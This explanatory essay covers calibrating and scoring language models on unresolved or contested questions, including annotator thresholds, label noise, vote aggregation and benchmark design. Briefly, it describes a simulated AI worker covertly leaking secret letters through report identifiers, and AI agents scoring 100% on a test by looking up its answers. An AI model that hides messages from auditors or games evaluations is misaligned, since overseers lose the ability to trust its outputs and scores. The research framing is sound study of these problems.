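# Answer keys for calibration: training and scoring language models on questions that never resolve

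## Calibration and why it needs an answer key

Calibration is how closely the probabilities that a person or machine gives to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists were checking their forecasts this way by the mid-twentieth century, psychologists later used the idea to study overconfidence, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. People ask these models about medicine, law and politics, and an answer is more useful if it comes with a well-calibrated probability that it is correct.

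Checking whether the number is right requires an answer key, a set of reference answers to compare it with. For a forecast of rain tomorrow, tomorrow's weather supplies the key. No event supplies one for the origin of a pandemic, or for the effect of a policy that no government tried. Such questions are unresolved, meaning that they are factual but have no agreed answer when the model is trained or scored. If informed people also disagree about the answer, the question is contested. Users often ask models unresolved questions, so anyone who wants calibrated answers to them must get a key from people or other models, or find a way to manage without one.

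### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

A credence is the probability that a person or a model assigns to a claim. A juror who thinks it 70% likely that the defendant was at the scene has a credence of 0.7, whether or not she says so. A language model's credence is harder to identify. A model will print a number on request, but Dixon (2026) points out in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that a printed 70% may reflect rounding or a convention about following instructions. There is some evidence of rounding. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025, and several gave only round figures on one task. For some models, a researcher can also compute the probability of the words themselves, such as how likely the model is to write "yes" rather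 than "no". This number can differ from the printed one, and Dixon claims no access to a "true belief" behind either. Calibration studies mostly take one of these numbers as the model's credence and check how well calibrated it is.

The check has a short formal statement, which Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, write as

E[Y | h(Q, A) = p] = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

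Q is a question, A is the model's answer, h(Q, A) is the confidence attached to that answer, and Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the confidence is calibrated, a share p of the answers given with confidence p are correct.

Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so it can't be judged from a single answer. If a model gives a claim 70% and the claim proves false, the model may still be perfectly calibrated, because a calibrated model is wrong about three in ten of the claims it gives 70%. The result also depends on which claims are in the set. Manggala and colleagues give an example with four answers, all at confidence 0.8, whose real chances of being correct are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so the model is calibrated on the four together. But the average is 0.65 for the first two answers and 0.95 for the last two. If each pair covers a different topic,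 the model is overconfident for a user who asks only about the first topic and underconfident for a user who asks only about the second.

Real models behave like this on a larger scale. Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and, with one exception, underconfident on easier science and reading questions. In another task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then stated the probability that the guess was close. Official life tables supplied the true probability. When "close" meant within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Good calibration on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another, including unresolved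 questions, which are almost by definition a different set.

The most common single score for a probability comes from the U.S. Weather Bureau. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed it as a way to grade rain forecasts without tempting forecasters to say something they didn't believe. For a yes-or-no question, the modern form of the Brier score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this score to rank language models against human forecasters.

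This score rewards honesty. If your real credence is p and you report f, the score you expect is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Your report doesn't affect the second term. The first is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so you expect the lowest score by reporting exactly what you believe. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule (strictly proper, if honesty is the only best report).

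The Brier score measures more than calibration. Brier worked through ten real forecasts made on occasions when rain fell three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 and gives double the modern figure. Had he said "30%" every time, he would have been perfectly calibrated but scored a worse 0.42, because his forecasts would not have distinguished wet days from dry ones. The score also depends on which questions it covers. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that raw Brier scores stopped being a fair way to rank forecasters once they answered different sets of questions, and the institute now adjusts the scores for difficulty. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also cautions that absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the questions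 in the set.

Both calibration and the Brier score contain a symbol, Y or o, for what actually happened. An unresolved question leaves that symbol blank.

### Why some questions have no answer yet

Questions lack an answer for different reasons. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers write some 3,400 questions without a definite answer, in six categories. The relevant categories here are questions about the future, unsolved problems in science or history, and hypotheticals. The other three are questions that rest on a false assumption, questions too vague to answer, and matters of taste such as "How do you describe happiness?" Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews ways to get honest answers that nobody can check and sorts the cases by who can observe the truth and when. Together, the two schemes suggest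 four kinds of unresolved factual question.

Some answers simply come late. How many people will pandemics kill over the next hundred years? The question, from Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, has an answer that people will one day be able to count, but no one who forecasts it now will live to see the count. Lateness is the mildest of the four conditions. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule keeps its virtue even if verification is merely possible: as long as there is some chance that somebody will eventually score the forecast, honesty remains the best policy. (Whether anyone can collect a reward in a hundred years is a different matter.)

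Other answers never become observable. For example, nobody can observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 if the federal government had imposed a nationwide mask mandate that spring. Karger and colleagues explain why comparing two ordinary forecasts, deaths if there is a mandate and deaths if there isn't, would give a misleading estimate of the mandate's effect. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster could be sure that masks save lives and still correctly predict more deaths if there is a mandate. Whether or not a mandate is imposed, the outcome resolves only one of the two forecasts and leaves the question of the mandate's effect unresolved.

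Other questions never resolve because the evidence about a past event is lost. Someone fired the first shot at Lexington on 19 April 1775, and people standing on the green may have seen who it was, but the testimony conflicts and the witnesses are dead.

Finally, experts may disagree even when the evidence is available. Economists have published many studies of whether a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment, but they draw different conclusions from the same studies. Such a question has several possible answer keys, and the problem is choosing among them.

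A question can be unresolved for more than one reason. The origin of the COVID-19 pandemic is unresolved partly because early evidence is missing and partly because specialists weigh the remaining evidence differently.

### Ten claims at 70%

Suppose a model gives each of ten claims a probability of 70%. Six of the claims resolve, and five of those six (83%) turn out true. Scored on these six, the model looks somewhat underconfident.

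If the other four claims are all false, only 50% of the ten are true and the model is badly overconfident. If all four are true, the share is 90%. If two are true, the model is exactly calibrated. All of these cases are consistent with the six resolved claims, so those six cannot show whether the model is calibrated on all ten. The Brier score on all ten is also unknown. It is 0.16 on the six, but on the ten it could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.29, and 0.29 is worse than the score for saying 50% every time.

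Collecting more claims reduces the effect of chance but not the uncertainty from unresolved claims. If a model is perfectly calibrated, at least five of six independent claims it rates at 70% will come true about 42% of the time. With ten thousand claims at 70%, of which six thousand resolve and five thousand of those prove true, chance has almost no effect, but the share of all ten thousand that are true could still be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

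One way to narrow the range is to assume that the unresolved claims resemble the resolved ones. That is a strong assumption, since claims often stay unresolved because the evidence is thin or hard to read, and the results of Michael and colleagues suggest that overconfidence grows on such hard questions. The other way is to get labels for the missing four from a source other than events.

### What the key is for and who can supply it

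An answer key has two uses, scoring a model and training it. In scoring, a researcher compares the model's probabilities with the key and leaves the model unchanged. In training, a developer adjusts the model so that its outputs move towards the key. A bad key makes a score wrong, but someone with a better key can redo the measurement. Training on a bad key affects the answers every later user gets, and a label of "true" can push a probability well past what the evidence supports.

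The answer key can come from several sources. When a question resolves, the outcome provides the key, usually through a resolver, the person or body that declares what happened. Developers can also pay annotators to mark claims true or false, which works for almost anything, or use AI graders to do the same work more cheaply. Experts can give their own probabilities, so that the key contains numbers between 0 and 1 instead of verdicts. Other forecasters' predictions can also stand in for the outcome. Karger and colleagues, for example, score a forecast on an open prediction-market question by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast the day before. The model's own consistency is a partial check, since a model that gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its negation has made a mistake whether or not the claim is true.

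*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to calibrating a model without anyone supplying the answers. Its method uses only the pattern of answers from two models, a strong one with poor calibration and a weaker one with good calibration. In the paper's example, the strong model gives a probability of 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, which implies that the event happens 40% of the time overall. The weaker model always gives 50%. The two cannot both be calibrated, and if the weaker one is, an algorithm can move the strong one's probabilities towards agreement and guarantee a better score without any labels. On three families of small models, this cut the strong model's calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the weaker model is calibrated, or at least nearly so. Kong and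 colleagues suggest supporting that assumption with knowledge of the field or a small labelled set, but contested questions have no such labelled set.

Annotators have the opposite weakness, because they always provide a key, even when they shouldn't be sure of it. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested models on educational assessment, using the majority vote of three annotators as the key. For one model, Claude Haiku, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy (where 0 is perfect) was 0.051 on decisions where the annotators were unanimous and 0.209 where they split two to one. The model may be worse calibrated on hard cases, or the majority may be wrong more often on those cases, so that the model is penalized for being rightly unsure. The measurement can't distinguish these explanations because it treats the majority vote as correct.

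### Mistakes and value judgments

A wrong label can come from a factual mistake. For example, an annotator judging whether a food additive raises the risk of cancer might misread a study and mark the claim false. Anyone who reads the study properly can correct the label.

Two annotators can also disagree without any such mistake. Suppose both have read the study and think it 80% likely that the additive is harmful. One marks the claim "true" because she thinks missing a carcinogen is much worse than frightening people about a harmless powder. The other marks it "false" because he wants to be 95% sure before endorsing a claim that could shut a factory. They disagree only about how bad each error would be, a value judgment that philosophers discuss as inductive risk. Deciding which questions matter enough to go into the key, or whose opinion counts as expert, also involves value judgments.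 And some people who supply answers want a particular outcome. Lehmann remarks that a policy-maker's adviser usually has political beliefs and may shade the answer to influence the decision.

"80% likely to be harmful" sounds like a neutral description of the additive, with nothing in it about factories or frightened shoppers. But if a developer trained the model on those two annotators' labels, the number may depend on which of them labelled more, and the user can't see this. Comparing rain forecasts with the weather would soon reveal a bias towards caution, but an unresolved question has no outcome to compare the number with.

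## What a model learns from a label

The two annotators who judged the food additive gave opposite labels, though both thought it 80% likely to be harmful. A model trained on such labels will learn a probability for the additive that depends on the loss, the score that training minimizes. We can find that probability with a little algebra.

### Training finds the annotators' rate

Suppose a model can't tell the claims in some group apart, so it gives them all the same probability p, and annotators mark a share q of them "true". Training with the Brier score treats each label as if it were the outcome. A "true" label costs the model (1 − p)² and a "false" label costs it p², so the average loss is

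L(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is the formula for a forecaster's expected Brier score, with the annotators' rate in place of the forecaster's credence. The loss is therefore smallest when p equals q, so the model does best by reporting the rate at which annotators say "true".

Training moves p to q in small steps. Each "true" label pushes p up in proportion to 1 − p, and each "false" label pushes it down in proportion to p. Suppose ten claims have seven "true" labels and three "false" ones. At p = 0.5, the upward pushes add up to 3.5 and the downward ones to 1.5, so p rises. At p = 0.7, both add up to 2.1, so p stays there. None of these steps depends on whether the claims are true. Language-model training more often uses the log loss, which is −log p for a "true" label and −log(1 − p) for a "false" one, but its minimum is also at p = q.

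Language models can pick up rates in this way from single examples. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained twelve models to produce random numbers from a distribution described in the prompt. In one version the training data gave the probability of every possible output, and in the other it contained only individual draws. Both versions cut the error on distributions outside the training set, typically by a factor of two to four. Training on single draws used about ten times as many steps in the main runs, but the results were statistically indistinguishable when both versions had the same number of steps. The task was producing numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that a model will state a learned rate when someone asks how likely a claim is.

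A real model may also fall short of the ideal that the algebra describes. Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the training objective rewards honest probabilities but does not guarantee that the trained model will give them. Data are limited, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. A contested claim may also appear only once in the training set, with one label, and a large model can tell it apart from every other claim, so q for that claim is either 0 or 1.

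If every label is correct, the annotators' rate q equals the share of claims in the group that are true, so a model that reports q is calibrated on those claims. It will also be calibrated on new claims if they resemble the labelled ones. If some labels are wrong, whether q equals the probability of truth depends on how they are wrong.

### Random mistakes

The simplest wrong labels are slips, such as a misread sentence or a click on the wrong button. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the rate that results. Let r be the real probability that a claim is true, a the chance that an annotator marks a true claim "false", and b the chance that an annotator marks a false claim "true". Then

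q = (1 − a)r + b(1 − r).

If annotators randomly mislabel 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a claim with a 90% probability of being true gets labeled "true" 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. For a claim at 60%, the rate is 58%, and for a claim at 99%, it is about 89%. Random errors pull these rates towards 50%, and at this error rate no claim can be labeled "true" more than 90% of the time on average.

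A claim that is 60% likely still gets an answer above 50%, and Menon and colleagues prove that this holds whenever true and false versions of the same claim are equally likely to be mislabeled. In principle, then, the errors don't affect a developer who only wants a yes or a no, but they do affect a user who acts on probabilities. A user who wants to act only on claims that are at least 90% likely should act on this model's answers of 82% or higher, but can work out that threshold only by knowing the error rate.

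Unequal error rates do more damage than equal ones. If annotators miss 20% of true claims and wrongly accept 5% of false ones, they will label a claim with a 60% chance of being true as true only 50% of the time. For a claim at 55%, the rate falls to about 46%, which makes the claim look more likely false than true. The errors cancel only if annotators wrongly reject as many true claims as they wrongly accept false ones. For claims at 60%, annotators who miss 20% of true claims would have to accept 30% of false ones, and at those error rates they would label claims at 80% true only 70% of the time.

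Anyone who knows a and b can reverse the formula to get r = (q − b)/(1 − a − b), which turns the 82% back into 90%. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) points out that the error rates are usually unknown and estimates them from "perfect examples", cases that belong to their class with certainty. Contested questions have no such cases. A developer could measure the annotators' error rates on resolved claims and apply them to contested questions, but this assumes that people make mistakes no more often on hard questions than on easy ones.

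### How costs become labels

The annotators who labeled the claim about the additive disagreed because they had different acceptance thresholds, not because any of them made a mistake. An acceptance threshold is the credence above which someone marks a claim "true", and it depends on how bad it seems to that person to accept a false claim or reject a true one.

Let A be the cost of marking a false claim "true" and B the cost of marking a true claim "false". An annotator with credence c who marks the claim "true" expects to pay (1 − c)A. Marking it "false" has an expected cost of cB. "True" is the cheaper label when (1 − c)A is less than cB, that is, when c is greater than

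t = A / (A + B).

If a false alarm and a missed carcinogen are equally bad, the threshold for endorsing a claim is 0.5. The annotator who wanted to be 95% sure before endorsing a claim that could shut a factory was treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed carcinogen, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95.

Choosing the label with the lowest expected cost is the standard rule in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies it to probabilities that a classifier has already produced, so two users with different costs can start from the same 60% probability and reach different decisions. In annotation, the annotators apply their own costs first, and the model learns only from their verdicts.

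Suppose that every annotator has a credence of 0.6 in some contested claim. If they consider both kinds of error equally bad, the threshold for marking the claim "true" is 0.5, so they all mark it "true" and training pushes the model towards a probability of 1. If they consider wrongly marking it "true" three times as bad as wrongly marking it "false", the threshold is 0.75, so they all mark it "false" and training pushes the model towards 0. The evidence and the credences are the same in both cases. A model that reported 0.6 would have a Brier loss of 0.16 on each label in the first case and 0.36 in the second, while a model that reported 1 in the first case and 0 in the second would have no loss. Adding annotators with the same credence and the same view of the errors would not change the labels.

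Annotators usually disagree somewhat, which reduces the effect. Suppose their credences are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, with an average of 0.6 as before. With a threshold of 0.5, three-quarters of them mark the claim "true". With a threshold of 0.75, only one in eight does. A model that learns these rates will output 75% or 12.5%, depending on the threshold. The 62.5-point gap comes entirely from how bad the annotators consider each kind of mistake.

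An instruction such as "mark the claim true if it is more likely than not" would give all labelers the same threshold and make their labels comparable. But if they all had a credence of 0.6, they would all still mark the claim "true", and the labels would not show their uncertainty. The instruction also treats marking a false claim true as no worse than marking a true claim false, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can set a threshold without making a value judgment about how bad each error is.

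Thresholds vary even among trained people, as with radiologists who read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021) compared radiologists in India and the United States. Those in India generally raised fewer false alarms and missed more cases, and the study suggests that working conditions may be part of the reason. Tuberculosis is common in India, so a radiologist who flags too many X-rays sends clinics more patients than they can test, whereas in the United States the priority is to prevent a rare outbreak. Even among the nine radiologists based in India, the share of cases caught ranged from 69% to 87%.

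Annotators with the same values may still mark claims "true" at different rates because they differ in skill. One who marks few claims "true" may be cautious, or may be bad at spotting good evidence. Economists often attributed such differences to preferences alone. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) also allows for differences in skill among radiologists, and shows that a researcher can partly separate skill from preferences if patients reach doctors more or less at random. Measuring skill requires some way to find out who was right, so skill and preferences are much harder to separate on contested questions.

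### Majority, share of votes or average credence

A developer with several labels for one claim has to decide how to combine them. The common method is a majority vote, which yields a hard label, "true" or "false". The share of annotators who said "true" gives a soft label, a number between 0 and 1. A developer could also ask annotators for their credences and use the average. For the annotators whose credences range evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, the three methods give these labels:

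| Label | Equal costs (threshold 0.5) | Costs of 3 to 1 (threshold 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |
| Share of votes | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Average credence | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The soft label in the middle row, the share of votes, is easy to misread because it looks like a probability. It partly reflects the spread among annotators, but it changes with the threshold almost as easily as the majority does. Only the average credence is the same in both columns, because it doesn't require annotators to turn their credences into verdicts.

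A model can learn the same rate from hard labels as from soft ones if the developer picks one annotator at random for each claim and trains on that person's verdict. Over many similar claims, the average of these labels equals the share of votes. If the developer uses the majority verdict instead, the labels don't reflect the minority's votes.

The share of annotators who vote "true" would equal their credence in the claim if, for example, they all had a credence of 0.6 and their thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1, because 60% of the thresholds would then be below 0.6. But we have no particular reason to expect thresholds to be spread that way. The same 60% would also come from six annotators who are sure that the claim is true and four who are sure that it is false. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that very different sets of annotations can yield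 the same vote share in three collections of emotion labels, and recommends keeping each annotator's labels alongside any aggregate. For contested claims, a record of who gave each label would at least let a developer check whether one cautious annotator had produced most of the "false" labels.

Averaging annotators' credences also has problems. It requires people to report numbers honestly and to be reasonably calibrated, which most annotators have never practised. The average can also be too close to 50%. If two people reach 80% from independent evidence, someone with all the evidence would usually be more than 80% confident. And an annotator who wants the claim to be true can inflate a credence as easily as they can skew a verdict.

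### Disagreement among annotators and doubt about the fact

All of these methods use the spread of opinion to estimate how uncertain a claim is, but people can agree on an uncertain claim or disagree about one that has been proved. The annotators who all held a credence of 0.6 and all marked the claim "true" were unanimous but far from certain. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Many people insist that switching makes no difference, but a short proof shows that it doubles the chance of winning, so a split vote on that claim would not mean the answer is uncertain.

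Annotators disagree for many reasons. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts these into features of the data, such as ambiguous wording; features of the task, such as unclear instructions; and features of the annotators, including their backgrounds, preferences and mistakes. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) separates disagreement from each annotator's confidence and reliability, which a vote also leaves out. A developer who sees only a 60–40 split can't tell which of these factors produced it.

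*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes a distinction that works well for many labelling tasks. Disagreement that comes from errors or poor instructions is noise, which a developer should fix. Disagreement that arises because annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience is signal, which a developer should record. When annotators label whether a joke is offensive, the spread of their reactions may be most of what there is to know. But whether a virus escaped from a laboratory is a question of fact, so an accurate record of the spread would show what the annotators believe and still leave open how likely the escape was.

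### Calibrating a model to votes

Researchers have mostly studied the problems with majority votes on tasks like judging whether a joke is offensive, where people's judgments arguably are the answer. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They used the ChaosNLI dataset, which has 100 new votes for each sentence pair that had divided an earlier panel of five.

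An imagined oracle knows how people voted on each question and reports the vote shares as its probabilities. If 60 people chose "implies", 30 chose "neither" and 10 chose "contradicts", its probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its top answer always matches the majority, so it is right every time when the answer key is the majority vote. But its average confidence was only about 75%, so it looks badly underconfident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy. The oracle scored 0.25, where 0 is perfect. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model with 74% accuracy, scored better, at 0.14.

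The same effect complicates the finding about Claude Haiku and its three annotators. A model that chose the majority's answer on every two-to-one split and reported the vote share, 67%, as its confidence would show a gap of 0.33 between confidence and accuracy. It would look worse than Haiku, whose gap was 0.209.

Baan and colleagues suggest comparing a model's probabilities with the vote shares one item at a time. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences, so a model that gives 90–10 where people split 60–40 is off by 0.3. They also tested temperature scaling, a common fix that divides a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes all the probabilities less extreme. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error against the majority from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the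 human votes only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. It had reduced the number of both very bad and nearly perfect probabilities.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that repairs of this kind can worsen calibration without anyone noticing. Its toy problem has three clusters of points, two of them clear-cut. In the third, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, but majority voting gives every point the same label. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels chose a temperature of 0.62, which makes the probabilities more extreme. Calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when scored against those labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when scored against labels drawn at random from the annotators' 70–30 split.

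On the ambiguous points, the majority key has a rate of 1 where the annotators' rate is 0.7, so the loss rewards probabilities near 1 when the temperature is fitted to that key. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the fitted temperature is always too low and that the resulting error on an item doesn't shrink as annotators disagree more about it. In their experiments, the error grew steadily with disagreement.

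Tao and colleagues' main remedy is to fit the correction to the annotators' full distribution of votes. If a developer has only one label per item, fitting to those labels works nearly as well, provided each comes from a randomly chosen annotator. If only the majority votes are available, the method softens each one by the model's average uncertainty. The researchers tested these methods on four datasets, with two models on each. The table gives the calibration error for one model per dataset, measured against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution.

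| Dataset | Fitted to majority votes | Softened majority votes | One random annotator per item | Full vote distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 10.6% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 18.7% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 8.4% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 22.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 3.9% |

Across all eight combinations, using the full vote distribution cut the error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Softened majority votes cut it by 9% to 77%, a wider range because a model's uncertainty is sometimes a poor guide to human disagreement. The best evidence that the problem was the key rather than the method is a test of the same flexible correction with both keys. On the sentence pairs, it left an error of 11.6% when fitted to majority votes, slightly worse than ordinary temperature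 scaling, and 2.6% when fitted to the vote distribution.

The photographs have about 51 real annotations each and the sentence pairs have 100. The skin-lesion datasets had no such annotations, so Tao and colleagues simulated dermatologists, with error rates chosen to match the agreement reported among real ones, and they advise caution about the absolute figures for those datasets. The simulation also shows the limit of matching annotators. In the ISIC data, a simulated dermatologist labels a melanoma as a melanoma 73% of the time, so a model that matched the annotators perfectly would give every such lesion 73%. That accurately forecasts the next dermatologist's label, but the patient wants to know whether the lesion is cancer, which a biopsy could determine.

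Tao and colleagues use "true label" to mean a label drawn at random from the annotators' labels, so their results show how closely a model can match the people who labelled the data. On a contested factual question, the method would also reproduce those people's thresholds. With the annotators whose credences ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, training on one random label per claim would lead the model to assign a probability of 75% or 12.5%, depending on the consequences of a wrong label.

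### When the true probability is known

To measure how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, rather than from people's labels, a researcher needs cases where the true probability is known. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) create such cases in *ProbabilityBench* by writing the rules of three small simulated worlds, about the acceptance of scientific papers, company defaults and leaks of confidential information. A model reads a short memo that reveals only some of the facts. Dai and colleagues know how often each outcome occurs with each combination of visible facts, so they can calculate the exact probability for every memo.

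In the leak world, an AI worker files reports under a 16-letter identifier, and half the time it leaks a secret letter by planting it there at a fixed position. In one memo, the auditor knows only that the secret lies between a and h, and the letter at that position is h. The chance of seeing an h there is 1 in 8 if the worker planted the secret and 1 in 26 if the letter is random. The two possibilities started out equally likely, so the probability of a leak is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34, or 76.5%.

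An ordinary dataset would record only whether this worker had leaked the letter. With the exact probability, Dai and colleagues can score each answer separately using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero only when the model's probability matches the exact one, and otherwise equals the part of the expected log loss that a better forecaster could avoid. Unlike calibration, it penalizes a model that gives every paper the average acceptance rate, about 24%.

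Each of the sixteen models tested received 25 example memos marked with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was closest on the other two worlds. More examples didn't always help. As the number rose from zero to 50, the average divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, roughly doubled on paper acceptance, from 0.199 to 0.411. The divergence of Jev, a model built to return probabilities over a set of options, fell from 0.248 to 0.203. The examples carry hard labels with no errors, but a handful of them can still lead a model away from the right probability.

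Dai and colleagues also tested the measures used to score predictions. They gave the true probabilities to a standard estimate of calibration error that checks subgroups separately. The estimate was above zero at every sample size, purely because of chance in the sampled outcomes. In another test, some AI agents had access to the test answers and scored 100% against them, mostly by looking them up. The same predictions were less accurate, when compared with the true probabilities, than the best possible guesses from the memos.

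These worlds contain no annotators, and no one can write down the rules that produced a real pandemic. But the leak memo shows how easily labels could mislead even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Auditors who calculated a 76.5% probability that the claim was true would all mark it "true" if they thought a false accusation was three times as bad as a missed leak, but "false" if they thought it was four times as bad.

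## Deciding which questions count as settled

Developers choose which claims to send to annotators and what kind of answer to ask for. A developer who asks annotators to mark a claim "true" or "false" has already decided that it has one right answer. The developer could instead treat the claim as contested and train the model to give a probability or describe several views, or leave the claim out of the answer key. This choice can affect the model's final probability as much as the labels do.

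### One claim, sorted four ways

An answer key might include the claim that aspartame, an artificial sweetener, raises the risk of cancer in the amounts people usually consume. Whoever labels it has to decide how to interpret two verdicts from the World Health Organization, issued on the same day in July 2023. Its International Agency for Research on Cancer classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", while an expert committee it runs jointly with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization left the acceptable daily intake unchanged. The verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, because the agency judges how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer at all, while the committee judges how much of it is safe to consume. The US Food and Drug Administration said the same day that it disagreed with the agency's reading of the studies.

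Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone who had read all the evidence carefully would think the claim 20% likely to be true.

| How the developer sorts the claim | What the model trains on | The model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, following the food regulator | The label "false" | Close to 0% |
| Contested, with a probability | The soft label 0.2 | Close to 20% |
| Contested, with several views | An answer describing both sides | Not fixed by this training |
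| Excluded | Nothing about this claim | Depends on other claims |

Treating the claim as settled makes the model overconfident, and scoring it against its own answer key can't detect this. If the developer treats a hundred claims like this one as settled and labels them all "false", the model learns to answer 0%, though about twenty of the claims are true. Scored against the key, this model gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and a model that answers 20% gets 0.04. If anyone could score both against the truth, the model that answers 0% would get 0.20, and the one that answers 20% would get a better score of 0.16.

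A model trained to describe several views learns to report that one agency found some evidence of a cancer risk and that regulators consider current limits safe. Both statements are accurate, but a reader can't tell from them whether the chance that the risk is real is one in two or one in five.

Users can still ask about an excluded claim, and the model will have to infer a probability from the claims it did train on. Suppose the key contains forty settled claims of the form "ingredient X causes cancer", and two are labeled true. A model that treats aspartame like the other ingredients will answer 5%. But the developer excluded aspartame because the evidence was mixed, so the rate among settled claims may be a poor estimate for it.

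Sorting also requires a threshold. If a developer calls a question settled once one answer is 80% likely, a claim that is 90% likely gets the label "true" and the model learns to answer 100%. If the developer requires 95%, the same claim counts as contested and the model learns to answer 90%, or to describe two sides. The right threshold depends on whether it seems worse to present an open question as settled or to include a view with little evidence. Annotators make a similar trade-off when they mark a claim "true" or "false", but their votes leave a record of the split, while a question that a developer discards may leave no record.

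### How standard tests keep contested questions out

The best-known tests of factual knowledge deliberately exclude contested questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI built to test how often models answer correctly and whether they "know what they know". OpenAI paid people to write and check the questions, each of which had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct, so the question has to ask which city or which company.

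A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI dropped a question if the two answers differed or if the second trainer judged that the question didn't have a single, indisputable answer. The trainers' sources also had to include at least two different websites.

Agreement between two people would be a weak filter by itself. Suppose that 60% of trainers would give one answer to a disputed question and 40% another. Two trainers working independently would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and about three in ten of those agreements would be on the minority's answer. Trainers also often consulted the same source, since Wikipedia supplied evidence for about 3,500 of the questions, and this makes agreement more likely. The second trainer's veto is therefore important, and it rests on one person's judgment of what is open to dispute.

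Some disputed questions got through anyway. When a third trainer answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, 28 of the mismatches turned out to be faults in the questions or reference answers, so Wei and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 3%. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The grader marks an answer "incorrect" if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even if the model hedges, so a model that reported both dates would presumably score worse than one that gave only the date in the key.

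*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) corrected the set's labels, removed duplicates, balanced topics and reconciled sources, leaving 1,000 questions. This makes the test a better measure of memory and leaves even fewer questions on which sources conflict. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continually trained models, uses the reduced set and describes its questions as having "single indisputable answers".

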